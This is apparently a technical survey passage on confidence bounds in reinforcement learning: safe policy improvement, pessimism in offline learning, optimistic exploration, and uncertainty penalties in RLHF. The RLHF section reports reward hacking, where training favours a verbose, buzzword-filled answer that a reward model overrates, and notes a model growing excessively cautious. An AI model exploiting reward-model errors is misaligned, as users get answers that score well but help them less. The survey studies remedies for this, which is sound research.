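Thomas and colleagues also give a repeated version called Daedalus. It keeps a list of accepted policies, starting with only the initial one. Each round, it runs the policy on the list with the highest predicted performance, collects a fixed number of new trajectories, and repeats the search and the test. If the candidate passes and looks better than the others, it joins the list.

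The error probability δ applies to each round separately, so over k rounds the probability of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as k × δ. For ten rounds with δ = 0.05, that limit is 50%. If the ten tests were independent and every candidate were just below the requirement, the probability would be about 40%. A user who wants a total error of at most 5% over ten rounds could set δ to 0.005. In the experiments, the requirement stayed fixed at the initial policy's estimated performance, so a new policy could be worse than the last accepted one without breaking the guarantee if it still met that requirement.

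The theory covers a version that discards old test data, so each test uses fresh trajectories. The experiments kept the old data, which makes later tests more powerful. But the result of one test then affects which policy runs next, and so the data used to choose the next candidate. A trajectory can therefore influence the choice of a candidate and later help test it. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small compared with the conservatism of the truncated bound, but they did not prove this.

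The experiments covered a 4 × 4 gridworld, the mountain-car task and a marketing problem based on data from a Fortune 20 company. In all three, the BCa bootstrap needed the fewest trajectories to find an improvement, followed by the t-test and then the truncated bound. In a single round on mountain car, the truncated bound never led to a change of policy with 50 trajectories. It produced an improvement with 900, or with 400 when the search mixed in the current policy. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods reached an optimal policy.

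Repeating the process made better use of the data. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and either the t-test or BCa, a single round produced policies with an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each accepted policy collects trajectories closer to those of the next candidate, which makes the importance weights less extreme and the lower bound tighter.

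The algorithm never accepted a bad policy in the gridworld or the marketing problem, and it accepted one in less than 0.6% of cases in mountain car, compared with the permitted 5%. These results are encouraging, but the marketing result comes from only ten runs, and the initial gridworld policy left room for improvement. When most candidates are better than the baseline, a test has few chances to accept a bad one, so a low error rate is weak evidence of how the bounds would perform on a harder set of candidates.

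### A confidence level for every outcome

A pass or a fail leaves out information that a manager may want, such as how large the improvement is likely to be. In their separate evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues plotted the confidence for every possible lower bound. The example was their advertising simulator, where the current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. At 95% confidence, the lower bounds were:

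| Data used | 95% lower bound, clicks per trajectory | Improvement over the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million trajectories from the current policy | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| 5 million trajectories from the current policy | 0.0803 | 5.0% |
| Those 5 million and 1 million from the new policy | 0.081 | 5.9% |

The new policy's true value was about 0.086, an improvement of about 12%, so the 0.81 that the paper prints for the last bound is evidently an error.

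The new policy already passed the test with 2 million trajectories. But an improvement of 0.7% might not have justified the cost of changing the system, so Thomas and colleagues collected another 3 million from the old policy before deploying the new one in the simulator. They then collected a final million from the new policy to check whether to continue. The real website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so a large company could realistically collect this much data, but few hospitals or schools could.

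### Choosing a policy when no more data will come

In high-confidence improvement, a failed test leaves the old policy in place while more data arrive. Some learners must choose a policy using only a fixed dataset. They can use pessimism, the rule of choosing the policy with the highest lower bound.

Suppose that each estimate Ĵ(π) in a class of policies is within b(π) of the true value J(π). The lower bound is then Ĵ(π) − b(π), and the width of the interval is 2b(π). Let π* be the best policy in the class and p the one with the highest lower bound. Then

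J(p) ≥ Ĵ(p) − b(p) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − b(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2b(π*)

The first step holds because p's lower bound is valid, the second because p has the highest lower bound, and the third because the estimate for π* is too low by at most b(π*). The value of the pessimistic choice, p, is therefore at most 2b(π*) below that of the best policy, however uncertain the estimates for the other policies are.

Now let g be the policy with the highest point estimate. The same reasoning gives

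J(g) ≥ Ĵ(g) − b(g) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − b(g) ≥ J(π*) − b(π*) − b(g)

Choosing by point estimate adds b(g), the uncertainty of the chosen policy, to the possible loss. If b is 0.03 for the best policy and 0.40 for one that the data cover poorly, choosing by lower bound loses at most 0.06, but choosing by point estimate can lose 0.43. The lower bound works well when the data are informative about just the best policy, while the point estimate is equally reliable only if they are informative about every policy that might be chosen.

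*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) attributes this difference to the unequal effects of overestimating and underestimating a policy. Overestimating a single bad policy can be enough to lead to a bad choice, while underestimating a good policy does little harm if another good policy has an accurate estimate.

Their example has 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time, and the log contains one trial of each. At least one of these 999 trials will almost certainly have been a success, which gives that action an observed success rate of 100%. The first action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 trials, so its observed rate will be lower. Choosing by point estimate therefore selects an action worth 0.01 over one worth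 0.99. With Hoeffding's inequality and a total error of 5% divided among the 1,000 actions, the lower bound for the first action is about 0.97. The bound for an action with a single trial is below zero, so choosing the action with the highest lower bound selects the first.

The example is extreme, but Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems resemble it. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, most of them are bad, and the data usually come from a few similar policies. Many bad policies will then have uncertain estimates, some of which will be far too high.

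The penalty has to differ between policies. Subtracting the same large constant from every estimate would produce valid lower bounds but wouldn't change how the policies rank.

### Pessimism over several steps

For a problem with many steps, nobody can list every policy and compute its bound. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the penalty to individual actions instead. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards:

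1. For each state and action, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty, Γ(s, a), that is larger where the data are less informative.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised estimate, and use that estimate as the state's value one step earlier.

The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, they exceed the estimation errors for all states, actions and steps at once. If they are, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

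2 Σₜ E[Γₜ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the expectation follows the states and actions that the *best* policy would visit. Suppose a problem has ten steps with a reward of up to 1 at each, and the penalty is 0.01 everywhere along the best policy's path. The algorithm then loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, even if the penalties elsewhere are enormous.

Jin and colleagues also studied problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and proved that no method can have a better worst-case guarantee than theirs on these problems, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. When the log covers the best policy's path often enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories.

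Many practical algorithms use a cruder penalty, based on how far a policy departs from the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming the greatest possible uncertainty wherever the two policies differ. The penalty remains even when the log contains plenty of data on an unusual action, so the method may never find the best policy, however much data it has. In their gridworld experiments, a penalty based on actual uncertainty did better. They used the cruder penalty for neural networks because they knew of no sound way to compute the uncertainty of a network's predictions.

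Those neural-network experiments used four simple video games and datasets of 500,000 transitions. The unpenalised method, which chooses by estimated value, worked well when the data came from varied behaviour, and badly when they came from a near-optimal player who rarely tried anything else. The cautious method copied the near-optimal player successfully and could improve somewhat on weaker ones. The exception was Freeway, where, with moderately varied data, the unpenalised method was close to optimal but the cautious one was barely better than imitation.

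### Is pessimism the best rule?

Freeway is not an isolated accident. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove that pessimism has no special claim to be the best rule in the worst case. They consider a choice among k actions, where the log contains nᵢ rewards for action i, and study rules that choose the action with the highest

average recorded reward + α / √nᵢ

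A negative α gives pessimism, a positive α gives optimism, and zero gives the ordinary point estimate. For every α in a range that includes standard confidence bounds on both sides, the worst-case loss is as low as any rule can achieve, apart from a logarithmic factor. This loss shrinks with the square root of the smallest nᵢ. Pessimism may miss the action with the fewest records if it is the best one, and the other rules may wrongly choose it if it is poor.

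Pessimism does worst when we reverse the example with 1,000 actions. Suppose the action with 10,000 trials succeeds 10% of the time, and each of the other 999 succeeds 99% of the time but has only one trial. Under pessimism, we choose the action with 10,000 trials, because its lower bound of about 0.08 is the only one above zero. This lowers the success rate by 0.89 compared with choosing any other action. Under optimism or the point estimate, we would almost certainly choose one of the better actions.

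The 2b(π*) guarantee is consistent with this, because the best policy in the reversed example is poorly recorded, which makes b(π*) large and the guarantee very weak. Xiao and colleagues show that no rule can be close to the best in every problem. For any rule that does well in one problem, there is a second problem in which its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than that of a rule suited to the second problem.

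They also offer two replies in defence of pessimism. The first concerns how often each kind of problem occurs. Suppose there are ten actions, a random five have unlimited records, and the other five have one record each. Pessimism then has a better guarantee than optimism unless the five well-recorded actions are exactly the five worst, which happens in 1 of 252 cases. In their simulations, pessimism and optimism each won in half of the problems with two actions, but the share in which pessimism won quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

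The second reply, from Xiao and colleagues, divides the loss by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value, even when one knows which action is best. By this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rule, while optimism and the point estimate can be arbitrarily worse. But the measure favors pessimism, because a large loss counts for less when the best action has few records. The result describes when pessimism works, but doesn't prove that everyone should prefer it.

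How well a pessimistic method works depends largely on who produced the log. Experienced doctors usually choose reasonable treatments, so their logs tend to cover the good options well, and a pessimistic method will choose among those. A log from a poor policy may contain almost only bad options, and the method will then choose the best of them.

Pessimism also suits someone who mainly wants to avoid making things worse. It chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, so if the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy's lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's. If the bounds hold, the chosen policy can therefore fall below the baseline by at most the width of the baseline's interval, which is usually narrow because the baseline produced the data. Optimism offers no such protection. In the original two-policy example, it would choose B, whose lower bound is far below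 the baseline.

### What caution costs

Every rule that rejects uncertain policies will reject some good ones. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.55 and a new policy is really worth 0.60. If errors are normal, the chance that its 95% lower bound exceeds the baseline depends on the standard error:

| Standard error | Estimate needed to pass | Chance that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.583 | 80% |
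| 0.04 | 0.616 | 35% |
| 0.15 | 0.797 | 9% |

The last policy would be rejected more than nine times out of ten, although it is just as good as the first. Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. If the new policy were worth 0.56, an 80% chance of passing would require a standard error of 0.004, which would take 25 times as much data as in the first row.

Waiting for that data also has a downside. In the marketing study, the new policy earned about 0.0095 more clicks per trajectory than the old one, so collecting the extra 3 million trajectories from the old policy on a real website would have meant about 28,500 fewer clicks. In medicine, patients would continue to receive the worse treatment. Running the new policy on a small share of cases might have reduced the loss and provided more information, but the lower bound alone gives no reason to do so.

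Radi Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, use approximate lower bounds from the bootstrap because strict ones need too many trajectories for their purposes. The approximate bounds give a weaker guarantee. Their procedure requests a batch of trajectories, adds part of it to the training data, improves the policy and tests it on the rest of the batch. It repeats this until the lower bound on the new policy's value exceeds the value of the existing policy. Each test uses data the policy was not trained on, but the procedure stops at the first pass, so a policy that never improves gets another chance to pass by luck in every round. If each round had an independent 5% chance of a false pass, a false pass would be more likely than not after 14 rounds. The experiments set a maximum number of rounds.

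More data from the same source may not help if overlap is poor. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises organisations in that case to report an interval for the policy's value and delay deployment until they can collect additional data. The survey treats poor overlap as the main limit on offline learning, since consistent improvement without overlap requires further assumptions. Collecting data on unfamiliar actions means trying them, which a strictly cautious rule forbids.

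### Penalising uncertain rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models have a related problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns from their preferences to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. The language model is the policy, and a complete answer is the action. The score is a point estimate of how good the answer is, and training searches a huge number of possible answers for high scores. It therefore tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

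*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief and practical tip. A concise, useful answer scored 8.0, and a long one full of buzzwords and bold type scored 20.0. The training method compares each answer with the group's average, which was 9.0, and rescales the difference. Training therefore encouraged the long answer, with a weight of +1.66, and discouraged the useful one, with a weight of −0.15.

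One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score, as pessimism does with policy values. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, compared this with ordinary training. Their reward model, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, predicts a mean score r and a standard deviation for each answer. From these it computes an uncertainty u, and the language model trains on

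r − λu

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With an ordinary reward model and no penalty, the language model's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell. With the penalised scores, it kept improving for longer and reached a higher maximum. The language model trained on ordinary scores also became excessively cautious about safety in its answers, while the other continued to answer helpfully.

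This comparison changed the reward model as well as adding a penalty, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Even without the penalty, the new reward model identified the preferred answer on a standard benchmark slightly more often than the old one, 84.2% of the time against 82.9%. Averaging the scores of five ordinary reward models raised accuracy to 84.8% but took five times as much computation. Taking the lowest of the five scores, a more pessimistic rule, gave 82.4%.

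Sun and colleagues also use an unusual measure of uncertainty, u, which is the average overlap between the predicted distribution of an answer's score and the distributions for other recent answers. As it should be, u was higher on unfamiliar material, such as mathematics, legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary conversation. But if every standard deviation is 1, two answers with the same mean score overlap completely, while an answer that scores 4 points higher than another has an overlap of only 0.14 with it. Unlike a lower bound, this measure can therefore give a *smaller* penalty to an answer with a suspiciously high score, unless the reward model also gives that answer a large standard deviation.

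How much a cautious method helps depends on the quality of the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small language model that summarises posts to test a training method designed to withstand errors in the reward model. When the reward model had trained on its data once, ordinary training gave a win rate of 21%, and the robust method gave between 20% and 60%, depending on its threshold. When the reward model had trained on its data five times, ordinary training reached 63%, and the robust method ranged from 50% to 68%. With the better reward model, caution offered a smaller gain, and a badly chosen threshold gave a worse result than ordinary training.

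Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a way to set the penalty without trial and error. Training normally includes a term, with strength β, that keeps the language model close to its original version. If the uncertainty about an answer's reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², their cautious reward is

μ − σ² / (2β)

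This formula comes from a more general one, which gives the average of several reward models' scores when β is very large and their lowest score when β is very small. The formula still needs a good estimate of σ². With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, and if all five overrate the same kind of answer, their similar scores will make the variance look small.

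*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty after training, when a system generates several answers and picks one. The method subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each answer's score before the system picks.

Pan and colleagues leave the score unchanged but give uncertain answers less weight in training. They also calibrate their intervals on held-out data, so the intervals have a stated coverage rate for answers similar to those data. But training keeps changing the answers the language model produces, and that rate may not hold for the new answers, which are where reward hacking occurs.

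## How does an upper bound guide exploration and planning?

A cautious rule rejects a policy that the log covers poorly, and coverage doesn't improve while nobody runs that policy. An optimistic rule avoids this problem by running the policy with the highest upper bound, and the reward it can lose by doing so is bounded.

As in the argument for pessimism, suppose that each estimate Ĵ(π) is within b(π) of the true value. Let π* be the best policy and o the one with the highest upper bound, Ĵ(o) + b(o). Then

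J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + b(π*) ≤ Ĵ(o) + b(o) ≤ J(o) + 2b(o)

The first step holds because the upper bound for π* is valid, the second because o has the highest upper bound, and the third because the estimate for o is too high by at most b(o). Running o therefore loses at most 2b(o), the width of its own interval, and every new trajectory narrows that interval. Under pessimism, the loss was limited by the width of the best policy's interval, which the learner may never collect the data to narrow.

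In the two-policy example, an optimistic organisation chooses B because B has the higher upper bound. Suppose each case is a success or a failure, A succeeds 60% of the time, and B's original estimate is about as informative as 11 direct trials. If B really succeeds only half the time and the new results match that rate, its upper bound falls below A's after about 50 cases. The organisation then switches to A, having had about five fewer successes than if it had used A from the start. If B really succeeds 70% of the time, the organisation keeps using it and gets about ten more successes per 100 cases than it would with A.

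None of these corrections can happen with a fixed dataset. In the earlier example with one excellent, well-recorded action and 999 poor ones with a single trial each, an optimistic planner picks a poor action and loses 0.98. The guarantee still holds, but it is almost uninformative because the interval for that action has not narrowed.

### How the losses add up

A learner that checks its bounds after every case needs wider margins than a 95% bound gives, because each check is another chance for a bound to fail. The best-known optimistic rule, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), allows for this. In the version that Munos (2014), in *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, analyses, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the upper bound for a policy is

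average return + √( 3 ln t / (2s) )

where t is the number of rounds so far and s is the number of times the learner has run that policy. The margin shrinks as s grows. It also grows very slowly with t, so a policy that the learner has neglected for a long time eventually gets another chance.

Suppose a policy is worse than the best one by a gap Δ. As long as the bounds hold, the learner runs it only while its interval is at least Δ wide, which requires s to be at most 6 ln t / Δ². Munos adds about four runs to allow for bounds that fail. For a gap of 0.1, this limits the worse policy to about 5,500 of the first 10,000 rounds, but only about 8,300 of the first million.

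Another limit holds whatever the gaps are. With K policies and n rounds, the expected regret is at most

√( Kn (6 ln n + 4.3) )

With two policies, that is an average loss of at most 0.11 per round over 10,000 rounds, and 0.013 over a million. Total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss tends to zero.

Choosing by point estimate, often called the *greedy* rule, has no such guarantee. Suppose the baseline is known to succeed in 55% of cases, and a new policy has a true success rate of 70%. A greedy learner tries the new policy and keeps it only while its observed success rate is above 55%. There is a 30% chance that the first trial fails and the learner drops the policy. There is a 21% chance that the first trial succeeds and the second fails, in which case the learner drops the policy because its observed rate is 50%. The learner therefore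 has a 51% chance of abandoning the better policy within two trials, and its expected success rate is then 15 percentage points lower on every later case. Under UCB, one success in two trials leaves an upper bound above 1, so the trials continue.

If early good luck inflates a policy's estimate, the greedy rule keeps running that policy, and the new results bring the estimate down. But the rule stops running a policy that is underrated, so no new results correct that estimate.

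### Planning in the most favourable world

A learner may have to pass through several dull states to reach an interesting one. Munos describes the general principle as following the best policy for the most favourable environment reasonably compatible with the observations. When the learner is only choosing among separate policies, this is the same as choosing the one with the highest upper bound.

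Suppose a robot tries a door 100 times and it opens 60 times. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.74 for the true probability that the door opens. An optimistic planner uses 0.74 if the room behind the door is valuable, and 0.46 if the robot is better off when the door stays shut.

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, is a simple version of this idea. It divides states into known ones, with enough data for an accurate model, and unknown ones. The planner uses the estimated model in the known states and assumes that every unknown state gives the highest possible reward forever.

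Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step on a familiar route, the highest possible reward is 1, and γ is 0.9. Staying on the route is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. An unexplored room is three unrewarded steps away, so R-max values the trip at

0.9³ × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29

and sends the robot there. Once the robot has enough data about the room, the planner replaces the imagined reward with the real one and plans again. If the room were five steps away, the trip would be worth about 5.9 and the robot would stay on its route. This is sensible, because even the best possible room would not repay the journey.

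R-max works for a reason similar to the guarantee above. If the optimistic plan stays in known states, the model is accurate there, so the plan achieves its predicted value and no other policy can do better. If the plan has a real chance of reaching an unknown state, the robot learns something. In a problem with a finite number of states, this learning can happen only a limited number of times.

Optimistic planning is also useful when the rules are known but there are too many possibilities to examine, as in Go. *Monte-Carlo tree search* plays simulated games and treats each choice of move as a small bandit problem. The estimated value of an early move depends on later choices, which are still improving, so a good branch can look poor until the search finds the right moves deep in the tree. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin, 2014) shows that UCT, a widely used version based on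 UCB, is "over-optimistic" in some sense, and that its regret can be very large in the worst case. One remedy it proposes uses margins that grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### OPTIMIST: learning about every policy from every trajectory

UCB learns about a policy only by running it, so it needs many runs when there are many policies. In the problem with 999 poor actions, Munos's limit allows about 91 runs of each over a million rounds, or about 90,000 wasted rounds in total. Off-policy evaluation can reduce this waste, because a trajectory from one policy also gives information about others.

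Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, built an algorithm on this idea and called it OPTIMIST. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate the value of every candidate policy from all the trajectories so far, whichever policies produced them.
2. Add a margin to each estimate to get an upper bound.
3. Run the policy with the highest upper bound for one episode, and add the new trajectory to the log.

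The weight of a trajectory is its probability under the candidate policy, divided by its average probability under all the policies run so far. Suppose a trajectory has probability 0.02 under the candidate, 0.01 under one earlier policy and 0.0001 under another, and each earlier policy has run equally often. Dividing by the probability under the policy that produced the trajectory would give a weight of 2 if the first policy produced it and 200 if the second did. Dividing by the average gives about 4 in either case, because one earlier policy that resembles the candidate is enough to keep the weight moderate.

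OPTIMIST caps the weights, so, as in the unusual-route example, an ordinary margin would not give a valid upper bound. Papini and colleagues solve this by using the mean squared weight, d, which the algorithm can calculate or bound from the policies themselves. With a cap of c and returns between 0 and 1, the cap can remove at most d/c. They let the cap grow in proportion to √t, so the possible loss shrinks as data accumulate. For t trajectories, the upper bound is

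capped estimate + 2.75 √( d ln(1/δ) / t )

The factor 2.75 includes 1 to cover what the cap may have removed. In the unusual-route example, d is about 250, so 1,000 trajectories give a margin of about 2.4 for δ = 0.05. The upper bound is valid but uninformative, since no return can exceed 1. An optimistic learner would then run the policy and soon discover the unusual route.

The margin shrinks with √t, and adding up such margins over T episodes gives a total that grows roughly with √T. The regret limit that Papini and colleagues proved is approximately proportional to

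√( v T ln T )

where v is the largest value that d can take. The number of policies enters only through a logarithm. If the policies are similar enough for v to be small, a thousand candidates cost little more than ten.

But v can be enormous. In the experiments, OPTIMIST chooses the centre of a bell curve and draws the policy's parameters from that curve before each episode. The weights therefore depend only on the drawn parameters and do not multiply from step to step. In the first experiment, the centres ranged from −1 to 1 and the curves had a standard deviation of 0.15. For two curves at opposite ends of that range, the mean squared weight is about 10⁷⁷, so the limit for this experiment is finite but far too large to be informative.

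OPTIMIST did much better than this limit suggests on a task that involved keeping a number close to zero without using much force, with 100 candidate settings to choose from. Over 5,000 episodes and 30 runs, it had much lower regret than UCB, which ignores the similarity between neighbouring settings. GPUCB, an optimistic method that assumes similar settings have similar values, did better still, even though the assumptions behind its guarantee did not hold.

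River Swim is a harder test of exploration. The agent can stay on the near bank for a small reward or swim against the current to a better one. PGPE, a standard method that improves its policy in small steps, ended up staying on the near bank. OPTIMIST learned to cross, both with 20 fixed candidates and with a grid that became finer over time. In Mountain Car, which needs less exploration, OPTIMIST learned a good policy quickly, but PGPE and a related method eventually overtook it. The River Swim test had only ten runs, and the Mountain Car test had only five.

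The main practical obstacle is finding the policy with the highest upper bound when the parameters are continuous. The bound has many peaks and no usable gradient, so Papini and colleagues search a grid. With ten parameters, a grid fine enough for √T regret, where T is the number of episodes, takes far too much computation. The coarser grid they can search gives regret proportional to T^0.9. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, this means regret of about 250,000 instead of 1,000.

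### Greedy and randomised alternatives

Sharing trajectories also weakens the case against the greedy rule. The greedy rule fails when a policy it abandons produces no more data, but if other policies' trajectories keep informing that policy's estimate, they correct an estimate that started too low by chance. For a finite set of policies, Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2021) proved in *Policy Optimization as Online Learning with Mediator Feedback* that the greedy rule's expected regret stays below a constant, however long it runs, if v is finite, but can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if v is infinite.

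They also improved the theory of OPTIMIST by showing that a slightly modified version has constant expected regret when v is finite, and otherwise has a regret bound similar to UCB's, which does not depend on v. So the optimistic bonus protects against poor overlap. This protection also matters when v is finite but very large. In a test with five policies, the greedy rule's regret grew almost linearly in that case too, because its constant regret bound was too large to matter within the experiment.

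A learner can also explore by adding randomness. *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, draws one plausible value for each policy from the learner's current beliefs and runs the policy with the highest draw. In the two-policy example, if the learner's beliefs match the estimates and standard errors, Thompson sampling would run B about 60% of the time and A about 40%, whereas optimism would run only B until B's upper bound fell below A's.

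RANDOMIST, the method of Metelli and colleagues, uses the same estimates as OPTIMIST but adds random noise instead of a fixed margin. The noise comes from simulated coin flips and shrinks as information accumulates. At the theoretically recommended setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 for a policy with an effective sample size of 100, and 0.014 for one with 10,000. The regret guarantees are similar to OPTIMIST's, and a random draw avoids the search for the highest upper bound. For continuous parameters, Metelli and colleagues offer only a heuristic version, without a guarantee.

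RANDOMIST usually beat OPTIMIST in the four five-policy problems, but OPTIMIST did better in one. UCB beat OPTIMIST when the policies shared little information. Thompson sampling did very well throughout, even though it did not use the information the policies shared, probably because it assumed the correct distribution of returns. In Mountain Car, RANDOMIST learned faster than OPTIMIST and the two gradient methods and finished with a better policy, though again over only five runs. In several tests, RANDOMIST worked best with much less noise than its guarantee requires.

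These results show that exploration needs some measure of uncertainty unless overlap is good, but not that the measure has to be an upper confidence bound.

### Choosing a policy with the minimax interval

Jiang and Huang's *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, which introduces an interval that measures model error, also examines choosing the policy with the highest upper or lower bound. It treats poor overlap as a kind of model error. If a policy reaches states that are missing from the log, no visit ratio can turn the logged data into that policy's data, and the interval widens.

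They proved that, in a finite problem where the log has unlimited data on some states and none on the others, maximising the upper bound gives exactly the R-max policy. Maximising the lower bound gives its cautious counterpart, which is computed as if unknown states gave the lowest possible reward forever. In the robot example, the trip to the unexplored room would be worth 7.29 under the upper bound and 0 under the lower bound, so a robot maximising the upper bound would go and one maximising the lower bound would stay. Both decisions follow from the same log and interval, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument for reporting both bounds.

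For larger problems, Jiang and Huang prove that the optimistic policy o is either close to optimal or explores. Let R be the highest possible reward per step, and let J(best) be the highest value among policies whose Q-functions the chosen class can represent. For every visit ratio in the other class,

distance ≥ (1 − γ) × (J(best) − J(o)) / (2R)

The distance is the total difference between o's discounted visits and the visits in the reweighted log. If the class of ratios can describe everything the log covers, a positive distance means o visits something outside the log.

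The minimum amount of exploration is small, however. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the highest possible value is 10, and a policy that falls 4 short of J(best) has to make only about 2% of its discounted visits outside the log. But the guarantee needs few assumptions. The class has to represent the Q-function of a good policy, while the corresponding lower-bound result needs it to represent the Q-function of every policy considered. The optimistic rule can tolerate a poorer model because an optimistic mistake leads to a trial that can expose it.

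The theory ignores sampling error. If every state has even one record, both rules reduce to relying on the estimated model, and they can overfit to that record. In the paper's appendix, Jiang and Huang suggest limiting extreme weights or using the bootstrap to prevent this. They also analyse only one round of exploration. Further rounds change the mixture of data, so a class of ratios that suited the first log may not suit the next.

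Their experiments are weak evidence for the optimistic rule. Optimising the policy, the Q-function and the visit ratio together was too difficult, so they tested a simplified version on CartPole with five random seeds. The cautious rule found good policies, and did better than DQN, a standard deep-learning method, when the log came from a nearly deterministic policy. The optimistic rule did not find a policy with a high return, but sometimes visited states and actions quite different from those in the log. This is what the theory predicts for a single round. They did not collect new data with the optimistic policy and check whether that data led to a better policy.

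### Optimism with neural networks

Papini and colleagues described existing approaches to exploration in problems with continuous actions as "largely heuristic". Deep-learning methods usually replace the confidence bound with a rough measure of disagreement between networks.

*Optimistic Actor-Critic*, which Ciosek and colleagues published in 2019, trains two networks to estimate the Q-function. It chooses which actions to explore using an approximate upper bound, which is the average of the two predictions plus a multiple of the gap between them. It trains the final policy on a cautious estimate instead. If the networks predict 5 and 6 for one action, and both predict 5.6 for another, the first has the lower average but may be the better one to explore. The method keeps the exploring policy close to the final one, partly because the upper bound is unreliable far from the data.

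H-UCRL, the algorithm that Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed in 2020, is closer to optimistic planning. It trains several networks to predict the next state, and their disagreement gives a range of plausible outcomes. The planner chooses both the agent's actions and the outcome within that range. If the models predict that a push will move an object by 2.0 metres, give or take 0.3, the planner can assume any distance from 1.7 to 2.3. Curi and colleagues found that this optimism helped most when actions carried a penalty. A learner that trusts its average prediction may stay still in that case, because moving brings a certain penalty but an uncertain reward.

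Both methods work from stored data, but neither computes an off-policy interval for the value of a whole policy:

| Method | What receives the optimistic value | Where the optimism comes from |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | each policy | the policy's own past returns |
| R-max | each unknown state | the highest possible reward |
| OPTIMIST | each policy | weighted trajectories from all past policies |
| Minimax upper bound | each policy | the least favourable error in the fitted functions |
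| Optimistic Actor-Critic | each action in each state | disagreement between two Q-networks |
| H-UCRL | each predicted next state | disagreement between learned models |

Only OPTIMIST and the minimax method use an off-policy interval in the sense of the earlier sections, and for both, the policy that maximises its upper bound is hard to find. A bonus for each state or action is much easier to use, because ordinary planning can add up the bonuses along a path without evaluating every policy separately. Neu and Pike-Burke proved that in finite problems, every algorithm that plans with an optimistic model has an equivalent version that adds bonuses to the estimated values, so using bonuses loses little generality in principle.

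The case for upper bounds in exploration is strong, but exploration methods don't usually use the intervals developed for off-policy evaluation. Those intervals are most useful when, as in the advertiser's problem, there are few candidate policies, each trial is expensive, and old trajectories are informative about new candidates.

### Exploring in language-model training

In the earlier language-model examples, a penalty for uncertainty stopped the model from exploiting errors in a fixed reward model. But if people keep judging new answers between rounds of training, an overrated answer receives a poor judgment, and the reward model can learn from it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for this online approach on the grounds that offline training cannot adapt its exploration, and so uses expensive human feedback inefficiently.

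Online training usually explores only through the language model's own randomness. If the model gives an excellent answer a probability of one in a million, people will probably never see it. Several recent methods therefore build optimism into the reward model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes their common form, which is to choose the reward model that maximises

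fit to past judgments + α × (value of the best policy under this reward model)

This is optimistic planning with a reward model in place of a model of the environment.

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) found a flaw in the formula for the exploration bonus. Comparisons between answers reveal only differences in reward, so training can raise the value of the best policy by adding the same amount to every answer's score, without changing which answers the policy prefers. They proved that with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the bonus has no effect on the resulting policy. With some other penalties, it even favours answers that the original model already gives often. Earlier methods work in practice because their implementations depart from this formula.

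Their replacement rewards the policy for moving probability away from answers that the original model tends to give. To avoid discouraging good answers, they apply it only to answers that lost a comparison. They compared three versions with the same training method without a bonus, using a reward model in place of human judges:

| Test | No bonus | Three versions of the new bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model, Mistral | 78.4% | 79.7% to 81.0% |
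| Win rate against the starting model, Llama | 73.1% | 74.3% to 75.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unfamiliar requests, Llama | 25.7% | 24.9% to 28.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama | 67.6% | 68.4% to 71.0% |

The gains are modest, and one version did worse than no bonus on AlpacaEval. The best earlier bonus reached 79.7% with Mistral and 74.2% with Llama, so the improvement is about one percentage point.

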